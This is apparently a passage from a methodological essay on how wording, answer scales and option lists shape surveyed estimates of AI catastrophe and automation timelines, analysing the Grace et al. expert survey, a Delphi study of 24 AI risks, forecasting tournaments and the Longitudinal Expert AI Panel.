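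Hints are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of partition dependence in general, though they could matter more in AI surveys than in these experiments. Members of the public have their own experience of weather and football, but on AI they may have only the questionnaire to go on. The AI researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' five-outcome question were specialists, so they had less reason to defer to the people who wrote it.

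Even if respondents could sensibly infer the authors' opinion from the options, their doing so would be a problem for anyone who uses the results. A government reading a survey wants to know what respondents believe from their own knowledge. If they have moved towards what they take to be the authors' opinion, the published average partly reflects that opinion, and a reader who treats the survey as independent confirmation of the authors' view counts that view twice.

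## What do different wordings of the same AI survey question show?

Most experiments on lists and answer options have asked about cars, patients or the weather. The nearest equivalent for AI is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by Grace and colleagues, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts, the research group that ran it, gave different wordings of some questions to random groups of respondents, so any difference between those groups' average answers must be due to either the wording or chance. The survey also allows looser comparisons, in which several things changed at once.

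Researchers gave these answers in October 2023, and AI has advanced considerably since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 the survey's leader, Katja Grace, replied to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared yet.

### A part that seemed likelier than the whole

At the end of the survey, each respondent answered one of three questions about human extinction or equally permanent and severe disempowerment. The general version asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause it. The control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the general version with a limit of 100 years. Grace and colleagues report these results:

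| Version | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. People could also destroy themselves with AI systems that work as intended. The question about losing control should therefore get a probability no higher than the general question, but its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

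Chance is an unlikely explanation. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 points in the general group and 26 in the control group, so the standard error of the gap (the typical size of a gap due to random sampling alone) is:

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = 1.2 points

The actual gap is about 2.7 times as large. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern in much smaller groups. The mean was 15.7% among the 149 people who answered the general version and 20.5% among the 162 who answered the control version. That gap is only 1.8 standard errors, but a second result in the same direction makes chance a less likely explanation.

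The medians, which were 5% and 10% in both years, make the effect look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for the control version, and that four-point difference moved the median from 5% to 10%.

The mean estimate was 16.2% with no time limit and 14.4% when the question covered only the next century. Adding a time limit should not raise the estimate, so the drop is in the right direction, but it is small enough that it could be chance. Taken at face value, the two means imply that respondents placed nearly nine tenths of the risk within the next century.

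### A vivid danger or a different question?

Strictly, an unpacking effect requires two descriptions of the same event, but the control version describes a narrower event. Support theory can still explain the result, because it allows people to see more support for a part than for the whole. The phrase "AI advances" is vague and may not bring a particular disaster to mind, whereas "inability to control" suggests how one could happen.

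The phrase may even have reminded some respondents of a scenario they had overlooked. This would be less surprising here than among AI safety specialists, since the respondents were AI researchers in general and only about 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The 100-year version is also consistent with this explanation, because it narrowed the event without suggesting a scenario, and its mean did not rise.

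The other possibility is that some people may have misread the control version as "if humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" Suppose a respondent gives loss of control a 20% chance, and extinction a 50% chance if control is lost. She should answer 10% to the question as written, but would answer 50% if she misread it. If those who misread the question answered 50% on average, and everyone else answered like the general group, one respondent in ten misreading the question would be enough to produce the whole gap.

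The phrase about disempowerment creates a similar problem. A respondent may think that people who cannot control their own machines are already severely disempowered, in which case being unable to control them almost guarantees the outcome.

The spread of the answers gives some support to the idea that a minority misread the question. The middle half of the answers covered 19 points for the general version and 29 for the control version, so the higher mean seems to come largely from people who gave big numbers. But a vivid story might also produce this spread, by affecting some people strongly and others not at all. AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while answering, which should have exposed the most common misunderstandings, though perhaps not one that affected a tenth of readers.

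Misreading seems at least as likely as unpacking. A plainer sentence could distinguish the two explanations, such as "humans will lose control of an advanced AI system, and this will cause extinction". With this wording, the gap should disappear if it came from misreading and remain if it came from unpacking. Either way, the effect is a modest three points on a base of 16, far smaller than the shifts in the fault-tree experiments.

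AI Impacts tested the effect of a longer list in one randomised comparison. It asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and defined the term with four examples for one group and five for the other. The extra example, research on bias in AI models, changed the average rating by only 0.03 standard deviations, a difference easily explained by chance. This is weak evidence about catastrophe estimates, because respondents chose a priority level rather than a probability, and the fifth example may have added little to the first four.

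Of the 1,345 people who rated how concerning 11 AI scenarios were, only 115 used the residual category to add one of their own. Most of the others may have thought the list was complete, or they may have added nothing because typing in a scenario takes more effort than ticking a box.

### "Extremely bad" as one outcome of five

Every respondent also answered a question about the long-run impact on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to assume that such machines would one day exist, and to divide 100% among five outcomes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for 2,704 people:

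| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

The mean for "extremely bad" is little more than half the 16.2% from the general extinction question. Going by the wording, it should have been at least as high, because respondents had to assume the machines would exist, and "extremely bad" can include disasters short of extinction.

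Partition dependence could explain the difference, because the extinction question has two possible outcomes and this one has five. The option-count formula reproduces both means if respondents put a weight (λ) of 0.52 on their evidence and that evidence alone supports a probability of 4%. But this fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and there are only two means to match.

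The 2022 survey is a better test because it used the same five outcomes. That year the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, close to the 15.7% for the general extinction question. To fit those figures, λ would have to be 0.90 and the probability supported by the evidence 13%. Researchers would then have lost much of their trust in their own evidence within about a year, and the probability it supported would have fallen by two thirds, while their answers to the extinction question barely moved. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, too few to estimate λ precisely, but a fixed layout of five options can't by itself explain a gap that was under two percentage points in one year and over seven in the next.

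Some of the gap may come from how respondents classify outcomes. The extinction question includes severe disempowerment, but none of the five outcomes mentions it, so a respondent could reasonably put it under "on balance bad". The two bad outcomes have a combined mean of 27%, which is large enough to include a 16.2% chance of extinction or disempowerment. A commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a post on the LessWrong forum, pointed out that the answers are also consistent if some people believe severe disempowerment would be good. A researcher who wanted to hand over power to wise machines would have no reason to call that outcome bad, though probably few respondents hold this view.

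The order of the questions may also contribute to the gap. In 2023, the five-outcome question came early and the extinction question came last, when respondents had spent longer thinking about advanced AI. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions between 2022 and 2023, which might explain why the gap grew.

Surveys that list the same five outcomes can still produce different estimates. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2% in a 2019 survey of 524 researchers by Zhang and colleagues, compared with 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The surveys were otherwise similar but not identical, so the sample or the surrounding questions may affect estimates as much as the number of options does.

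The anonymised answers from the 2023 survey are public, so anyone could test whether a list of dangers reminds people of ways that AI could go wrong. About half the respondents, chosen at random, rated the 11 concerning scenarios before they came to the five outcomes. If the list had this effect, this half should have given "extremely bad" a higher probability than the other half did.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

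The largest gap between two wordings is the one between the forecasts for automating every task and for automating every occupation. The year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance was:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close to it. Yet the answers imply that machines will be able to do every task, the more demanding milestone, decades before they can do every job.

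Before the question about every occupation, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last AI could replace, and estimated a date for it. The respondents asked about tasks were not given these preliminary questions.

Support theory predicts that such a list will lead respondents to give later dates for full automation. Full automation requires machines to be able to do every job, so each occupation a respondent considers is another possible reason it has not happened yet. Naming the jobs unpacks the "not yet" side of the question. Asking for one of the last occupations to be automated also prompts respondents to look for an unusual but lengthy component, the kind that raised time estimates in the study by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas.

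Grace and colleagues consider this explanation and several others. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. They may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Both questions told respondents to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt, but they could easily forget that instruction when picturing a hospital without surgeons.

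All of these may have contributed. The assumption about disruption seems unlikely to explain most of the 69-year gap unless respondents thought a serious breakdown quite likely. The other explanations are harder to rank because everyone who judged full automation of occupations had gone through the list first. AI Impacts could separate them by giving the list to a random half of each group.

A third method gave an estimate much closer to the one for tasks. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level performance since they began working in it, and Grace and colleagues projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. The projection covers only areas of AI research, so although it makes the occupations figure look like an outlier, it is weak evidence about work such as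 plumbing or surgery.

### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

The form of the answer can matter as much as the description of the event. When respondents estimated how many years it would take for there to be a given chance that machines could do every task, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. When they estimated the chance after a given number of years, it reached 50% after 34 years. AI Impacts does not know which form is more accurate and gives the two equal weight when combining them.

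A much larger effect appears in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues. They asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median was 5%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, they showed participants ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Participants then answered by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

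Those two figures cover extinction from any cause. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million, which differ by a factor of 600,000.

The follow-up changed the answers by changing the scale on which people expressed their judgement, not by unpacking extinction. Its examples concerned lightning and presidents, so they neither reminded people of ways humanity could die out nor divided extinction into parts. A person who regards extinction as "possible but very unlikely" may write 5% when the scale runs from 0 to 100, and one in many millions when the examples include odds that low. The "1 in X" format and the examples were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. Showing another group the same examples as percentages would help to distinguish them.

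The lower figure isn't necessarily better. It implies that human extinction by 2100 is less likely than a random newborn becoming president, and people may simply have picked a number near the smallest example they had seen.

If AI researchers are equally sensitive to the scale, their median of 5% is very weak evidence of what they believe. Grace thinks this unlikely. She argues in the FAQ that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that the many far higher answers could hardly all have been confused attempts to express a tiny number. She also notes that researchers who have thought more about the subject, and so have had more chances to compare it with other rare events, do not give lower figures. Their median on the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little.

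The argument about rounding is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates' median was also 5% on the percentage scale, yet people from the same sample later gave answers in the millionths. They can't have been rounding a precise number, and most likely didn't have one until they saw the scale. Grace's point about researchers who have thought more about AI is better evidence, although people who already worry about AI may be the ones who choose to think about it. AI researchers also use probabilities in their work, which should make them less dependent on the scale than the public. How much less is unknown, and even a small fraction of a 600,000-fold effect would matter.

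Answer scales can also be uneven. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) reused the general extinction question for an audience at Harvard but replaced the blank space with seven ranges. The two lowest were "under 5%" and 5–20%, and the highest was "above 95%". In their calculations, they counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. An answer of 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023, would therefore have counted as 12.5%, and an answer of 0.01% as 2.5%.

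Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the middle range, 40–60%. This is probably mostly because they had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The scale probably contributed a little too. A respondent with no firm opinion might take the middle range as the normal answer, but if the scale had a dozen options below 10%, she would be more likely to think a low answer was normal.

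### Objections to asking at all

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions that made respondents assume machines would one day outperform people at every task, and said almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion.

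The results give this complaint little support. The five-outcome question includes the assumption, yet its mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes is lower than the means of the three extinction questions, which do not include it. But respondents who doubt that such machines will ever exist still had to answer a question whose premise they reject, and readers who see only the 9% may forget that it is conditional.

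Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who later regretted taking part, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The control version comes closest to what he wanted, and it had the highest mean. If naming a cause makes a danger more vivid, a more specific questionnaire could produce more alarming figures even if it led to better thinking.

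Grace replied in the same article that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Her FAQ responds to several related criticisms without naming Dietterich. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and half the respondents judged everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest.

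These facts are good evidence that the survey did not drive sceptics away, but they do not show that sceptics and others would have given the same figures if the questions had been different. Grace calls the finding that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similar "robust across question variants", and the medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10% support this. But all four questions mention extinction and respondents answered all four in percentages, so the comparison does not test a change of answer scale, which moved the public's answers most.

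She also argues that if a random group gives at least 5% to a narrower version of the risk, the researchers as a whole must give at least 5% to the general one. This part of her argument assumes that people never judge a part more likely than the whole, but responses to the control version suggest that they sometimes do. Her conclusion still holds because the general version had a median of 5% on its own.

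Dietterich also complained more broadly that most respondents were guessing, and said that each risk needs careful analysis instead. Grace largely agrees with this. She writes that the forecasts are rough estimates and often a better reason to study the dangers urgently than to act on the exact numbers.

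## What total do separately rated AI risks imply?

Dietterich wanted a careful analysis of each risk, and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues partly provides one. Its 272 experts judged 24 AI risks one at a time and gave reasons. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24, assuming that companies and governments take no extra precautions. Nobody asked them for the chance that at least one of the 24 would cause such harm. Their ratings are consistent with a chance anywhere from about 22% to near certainty, depending on how the risks overlap.

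### Where the 24 figures come from

The 24 headings come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The headings range from toxic content and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the headings they claimed to know about, between eight and nine on average. The opacity of AI systems had 163 raters, and environmental harm had 34.

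The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over the five levels of harm twice, once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The published probability of catastrophe for each risk is the average number of points its raters gave to the top level.

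MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, and the thresholds of a million deaths and $100 billion in losses cover only some of them. Others include privacy and the environment, so a total surveillance state would count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

Smaller losses that add up over time may also count as catastrophic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the experts judged how much harm each risk would do over five years, and at least one reasoned in terms of annual losses. If so, fraud costing $21 billion a year would pass the threshold over the five years.

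The paper's text gives these probabilities of catastrophe, some of them rounded:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers) | 16.6% | 7% |
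| Governance failure | 14% | at least 5% |
| False information | 12.8% | at least 5% |

The count of 18 is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so risks rated just above 10% could easily fall below that level with a different panel. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a convenient reference level, and warn that small changes in how the harm levels are defined could move a risk across it.

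### From 22% to 94%

Risks are independent if the occurrence of one makes the others neither more nor less likely. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85, or 85%

The actual figures give a higher result. Another 11 risks outside the table each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and the remaining six each have at least a 5% chance. If all 24 risks are independent, those minimum values imply a 94% chance of at least one catastrophe.

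At the other extreme, the risks might overlap as much as their probabilities allow, so that whenever a less likely risk causes a catastrophe, the most likely one does too. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then equal the largest single probability, 21.5%.

| | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 24 probabilities | at least 261% | at least 159% |
| At least one catastrophe, if independent | at least 94% | at least 81% |
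| At least one catastrophe, with the greatest possible overlap | 21.5% | 12% |

The choice between these totals also affects how useful the precautions seem. They cut the total risk by nearly half if the risks overlap as much as possible, but by only about a seventh if the risks are independent, because many small risks remain.

The total could be higher than independence implies, even reaching 100%, if the catastrophes tended to exclude one another, though it is hard to see why a ruinous cyberattack would make mass unemployment less likely. Saeri and colleagues instead expect catastrophic outcomes to occur together, and they caution readers against inferring a high total from the 18 figures.

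The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, summarized the 18 figures in a press release as "at least a 10 per cent chance" of disaster. This is true but understated, since the figure for dangerous capabilities alone is more than twice that.

### How many headings does one disaster fall under?

The sum of 261% cannot be a probability, but it does have a meaning. It is the expected number of headings, out of 24, under which catastrophic harm occurs, so the panel's averages imply at least 2.6. This holds whether or not the risks are independent. Dividing 2.6 by the average number of headings involved when there is any catastrophe gives the chance of having one at all:

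| Average number of headings involved | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 12 | 22% |

Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills two million people. This one event could fall under five headings. It belongs under weapons and cyberattacks and under dangerous capabilities. It also belongs under competitive dynamics if the developer released the system too early to beat a rival, under governance failure if regulators had fallen behind, and under security vulnerabilities if the terrorists had to break the system's safeguards.

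An average of five headings per catastrophe would lower the total to about 52%, and it seems a more natural reading of the list than either extreme. Competitive dynamics and governance failure mostly make other disasters more likely, so a catastrophe they caused would usually fall under another heading too. An average of 12 is much harder to believe, because a typical catastrophe would have to involve half the list, which includes toxic content and the welfare of AI systems.

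The study's documents are inconsistent about whether the headings overlap. The supplement says the list was designed to be mutually exclusive and that this was important for the survey. A footnote in the main paper says that weapons and dangerous capabilities "overlap in practice", and that the people who compiled the list placed each risk under its most relevant heading. An expert who followed that rule would count the pandemic once, but one who asked whether dangerous capabilities could lead to a million deaths would count it under that heading too. The published answers don't show which the experts did.

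The sum alone is not evidence of subadditivity, because the headings overlap and nobody estimated the overall probability. An expert who believes there is a 20% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, and no chance of any other catastrophe, could consistently give 20% to each of the five headings the pandemic falls under, and her answers would sum to 100%.

### What averaging does to the total

Even if the risks were independent, 85% would probably overstate what the average expert believes. It comes from combining the average answers for each risk, which treats experts who disagree as if they all gave the average answer. Suppose half the experts give each of the 18 risks 19% and the other half give each of them 1%. The average for every risk is still 10%, as before. But the first group's answers imply a total of 98% and the second group's imply 16.5%, so the average of the experts' totals is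 57%.

Saeri and colleagues report that experts in the Delphi study diverged sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophe. People who worry about one risk also tend to worry about others. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest between specialists and superforecasters that Karger and colleagues ran, participants with higher estimates for AI also gave higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

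The same arithmetic applies to a single expert who thinks all the risks depend on how fast AI advances. If she gives fast progress a 50% chance, and each of the 18 risks a 19% chance with fast progress and a 1% chance without it, her total is also 57%.

The five-level scale may also have raised the individual figures. Dividing the probability equally among the levels would give each 20%, and the two highest averages are 21.5% and 21.0%. This could be a coincidence, since the other levels did not get equal shares and most of the 24 risks were well below 20%. But partition dependence would pull low estimates up towards 20%, and a small distortion matters more when it affects 18 estimates. Raising 18 independent risks from 5% to 10% each would raise their total from 60% to 85%.

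Selection could have had a similar effect. People rated the risks they knew about, and someone who has spent years studying AI-enabled weapons may worry about them more than the average expert does. But in at least one case, the specialists were less alarmed than the wider panel. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, while the experts who rated its severity had put it only 20th.

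### A single question about any AI-driven event

A different panel estimated something closer to the missing total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents gave the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

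At first sight, 62% by 2050 for a fairly modest event is hard to reconcile with 85%, or even 52%, by 2030 for a catastrophe. But the two surveys differ in almost every respect:

| | Delphi study | Expert panel, ninth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Specialists in AI risk, each rating only the risks they knew | AI experts, superforecasters and the public |
| Date of the survey | September to November 2025 | May to June 2026 |
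| Period covered | Five years, to late 2030 | To the end of 2050 |
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial threshold | More than $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Other harms that count | Loss of privacy, democratic collapse and others | None |
| What has to happen | Harm at that level from a risk, possibly cumulative | An event |
| Assumed precautions | None beyond existing practice | No stated assumption |
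| Form of the answer | 100 points over five levels, for each of 24 risks | One probability |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |

The difference in period is the easiest to reduce. The panel also estimated when the event would happen if it happened at all, and both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance of its coming by 2031. For the experts, this implies:

62% × 25% = 15.5% by 2031

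The result is approximate because it multiplies two medians. It is still lower than the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the death toll in the panel's question is 20,000 times smaller, which should have made the result higher.

Some of the remaining differences, perhaps most importantly cumulative losses, could explain this without any error. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that US victims told the FBI of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progresses slowly. AI will cause only part of that, but worldwide losses over five years could plausibly pass $100 billion without any event that the panel would count. The Delphi experts could also give points for damage to democracy or privacy, and they had to assume that nobody would introduce new precautions.

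Means are also more sensitive than medians to a few very high answers. If 80 of 100 experts put a risk at 5% and the other 20 put it at 80%, the mean is 20% and the median is 5%.

Risk specialists are not consistently more pessimistic than superforecasters, who gave the higher figure on the ninth wave's question. Saeri and colleagues do acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

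The comparison therefore gives some reason to suspect that rating risks separately inflated the Delphi figures, but it can't establish whether this happened or by how much. To test this, the same experts would also have had to estimate the chance of a catastrophic outcome under at least one heading.

### What is left for unnamed causes

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did judge both a whole and some of its parts. In 2022, 169 forecasters estimated the probability of a catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors). They gave a figure for each from any cause, and further figures for several named causes. In a summary written with the tournament's organisers, Rose Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

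| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of named causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |
| Left for unnamed causes | 1.07% | 0.53% |

Unnamed causes account for 12% of the catastrophe total and more than half of the extinction total. Subadditivity would have made the named causes add up to more than the total. Forecasters who had forgotten about unnamed causes would have left almost nothing for them.

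A large remainder for extinction makes some sense. The named causes leave out man-made climate change, technologies not yet invented, and several disasters at once. Nuclear war would leave survivors in remote places, so a forecaster may think that extinction would probably come from something not on the list. Overlap between the named causes would make the remainder larger still, because a nuclear war started by AI could count under both AI and nuclear war.

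But this subtraction is unreliable with medians, because the medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole. They would if ranking participants from least to most worried gave the same order on every question, but in the tournament the order was only roughly consistent.

The remainder is much smaller when calculated from means. Among superforecasters and experts combined, excluding answers of exactly zero, the mean estimate of the annual risk of extinction up to 2100 was 0.165%. The means were 0.120% for AI, 0.021% for nuclear weapons and 0.008% for natural causes other than pathogens. These three causes account for about 90% of the total, leaving about 10% for pathogens and everything unnamed. Medians for the same people and causes leave about half. Means have a weakness too, because a few people with very high estimates for AI dominate them. Still, most of the large remainder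 for extinction may come from using medians rather than from belief in unnamed dangers.

Timing may also matter. Participants answered the questions about pathogens only in a separate survey after the tournament, because the organisers' funders worried that the questions could give dangerous people ideas. Participants may have been thinking about the total differently by then.

Subtracting the AI risk from the total is even less reliable for the specialists. Their median totals were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the medians for AI were 12% and 3%. But the AI figures come from about 30 AI experts, while the totals come from a wider group that included specialists in nuclear weapons, biology and climate. The three percentage points that seem to be left for other causes of extinction therefore partly reflect the difference between the two groups.

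The panel's ninth wave addressed the problem of medians more directly. Panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale, with more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. With rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for one that AI directly caused. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 5% for everything else.

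The researchers also calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent and took the median of those shares, which avoids subtracting one group median from another. The median share was 67% with rapid progress. That equals 10 divided by 15, so the 5% is probably not far off.

With slow progress, AI's median share of the total was about 30% and its median probability was 2%. Dividing 2% by 0.30 gives a total of roughly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. This is only a rough check because it combines medians, but it suggests that experts expect faster AI progress to add to the other dangers without changing them much.

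Some of the experts would reject that division. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated dangers such as nuclear war as substantial risks in their own right. If an AI system gives a false warning of a missile attack and a president responds with a nuclear strike, the first group would probably call it an AI catastrophe, while the second might call it a nuclear one. Two experts could therefore agree on the probability of every disaster and still give AI very different shares of the total.

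## What happens when a list of AI scenarios leaves no room for anything else?

The students and mechanics who judged fault trees had an "all other problems" branch, though they put too little under it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in the summer of 2025 with a question that had no such branch. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and divided 100% among the three. The results came out that November, and within days people were arguing about what the answers meant.

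### Slow, moderate or rapid

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported the views of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The descriptions of the three scenarios took up several pages. These are a few of the details, with the experts' average answers:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI handles about half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
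| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home, as fast as most people | Do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Average answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

A critic objected online that people who expected little progress had no option, because even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of it. The critic put the chance of AI reaching the level that scenario described by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and noted that forecasters on a prediction website did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Another commenter added that calling this scenario "slow" and putting it at the bottom of the scale would influence how respondents thought about AI's current abilities.

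Murphy and colleagues' report, by contrast, described the same scenario as a plateau close to current levels, and one of them replied to the critic that some people thought AI had already reached that level. Later evidence counts against the critic's estimate for software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that by May 2026 an Anthropic model, Mythos, could do software tasks that take a person about three hours with 80% success. The slow scenario requires success on only about half of eight-hour jobs, so AI had probably reached or passed that level in software more than four years early. This result doesn't cover household robots, and a respondent who expected great progress in software but almost none in robotics had no scenario that described her view.

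The author's main defence was that panellists had to say which scenario would *best match* the world in 2030. A world with no progress is closer to "slow" than to the other two, and a world with superintelligent machines is closer to "rapid". Under that wording, the three options cover every possibility. The author agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" in its results, and promised to add them.

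This answers the logical objection, but it changes what the figures mean. "Slow" now covers both the slow scenario and any outcome with less progress. Someone who thinks AI will stall completely and someone who expects good robots by 2030 may both put 80% on it, and readers of the results couldn't tell them apart. The 23% for "rapid" includes worlds in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer but never writes a prize-worthy novel, as long as those worlds are closer to "rapid" than to "moderate", so the chance that everything in the "rapid" description comes true must be lower than 23%.

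### What a longer list would cost

The author also argued that a complete set of scenarios would have been too long, since each extra scenario adds reading and tired respondents give worse answers. The experts already spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The institute had tested versions of the question with a section on current capabilities, which would have helped with the disagreement over whether "slow" had already happened, but that section also took more time.

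The argument works well against adding three more page-long scenarios, but it is much weaker against adding "less progress than in the slow scenario", which takes one line. A general "none of these" option would have been worse. No real future will match several pages of predictions about songs, dishwashers and cancer cures, so a respondent who took the descriptions literally would have had to assign nearly all the probability to "none of these".

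According to the author, the panel's other questions covered the extremes better. In one, experts forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale from minor inventions to the rise of humans. They gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and a 15% chance that it would matter no more than the video recorder. People who expect very little from AI could say so on that scale, whereas most of them presumably answered "slow" on the three-scenario question.

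Leaving out an option below "slow" may also have changed the probabilities people gave. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios in a separate survey and reported that the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. They take this as evidence that economists expect significant advances. But moderate and rapid are two of the three options, so someone who divided their probability equally among the options would have given them 66.7%. With a fourth option below "slow", the same person would have given them 50%.

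The option-count formula from the research on partition dependence gives a rough idea of how much the missing fourth option could matter. If the economists put a weight (λ) of 0.8 on their evidence, adding that option would lower the 61.4% to about 58%. With a weight of 0.5, it would fall to about 53%. Both weights are invented, and the formula has failed on simpler questions than this one. Still, the economists would have to rely very heavily on the number of options listed for the addition to bring the figure below 50%.

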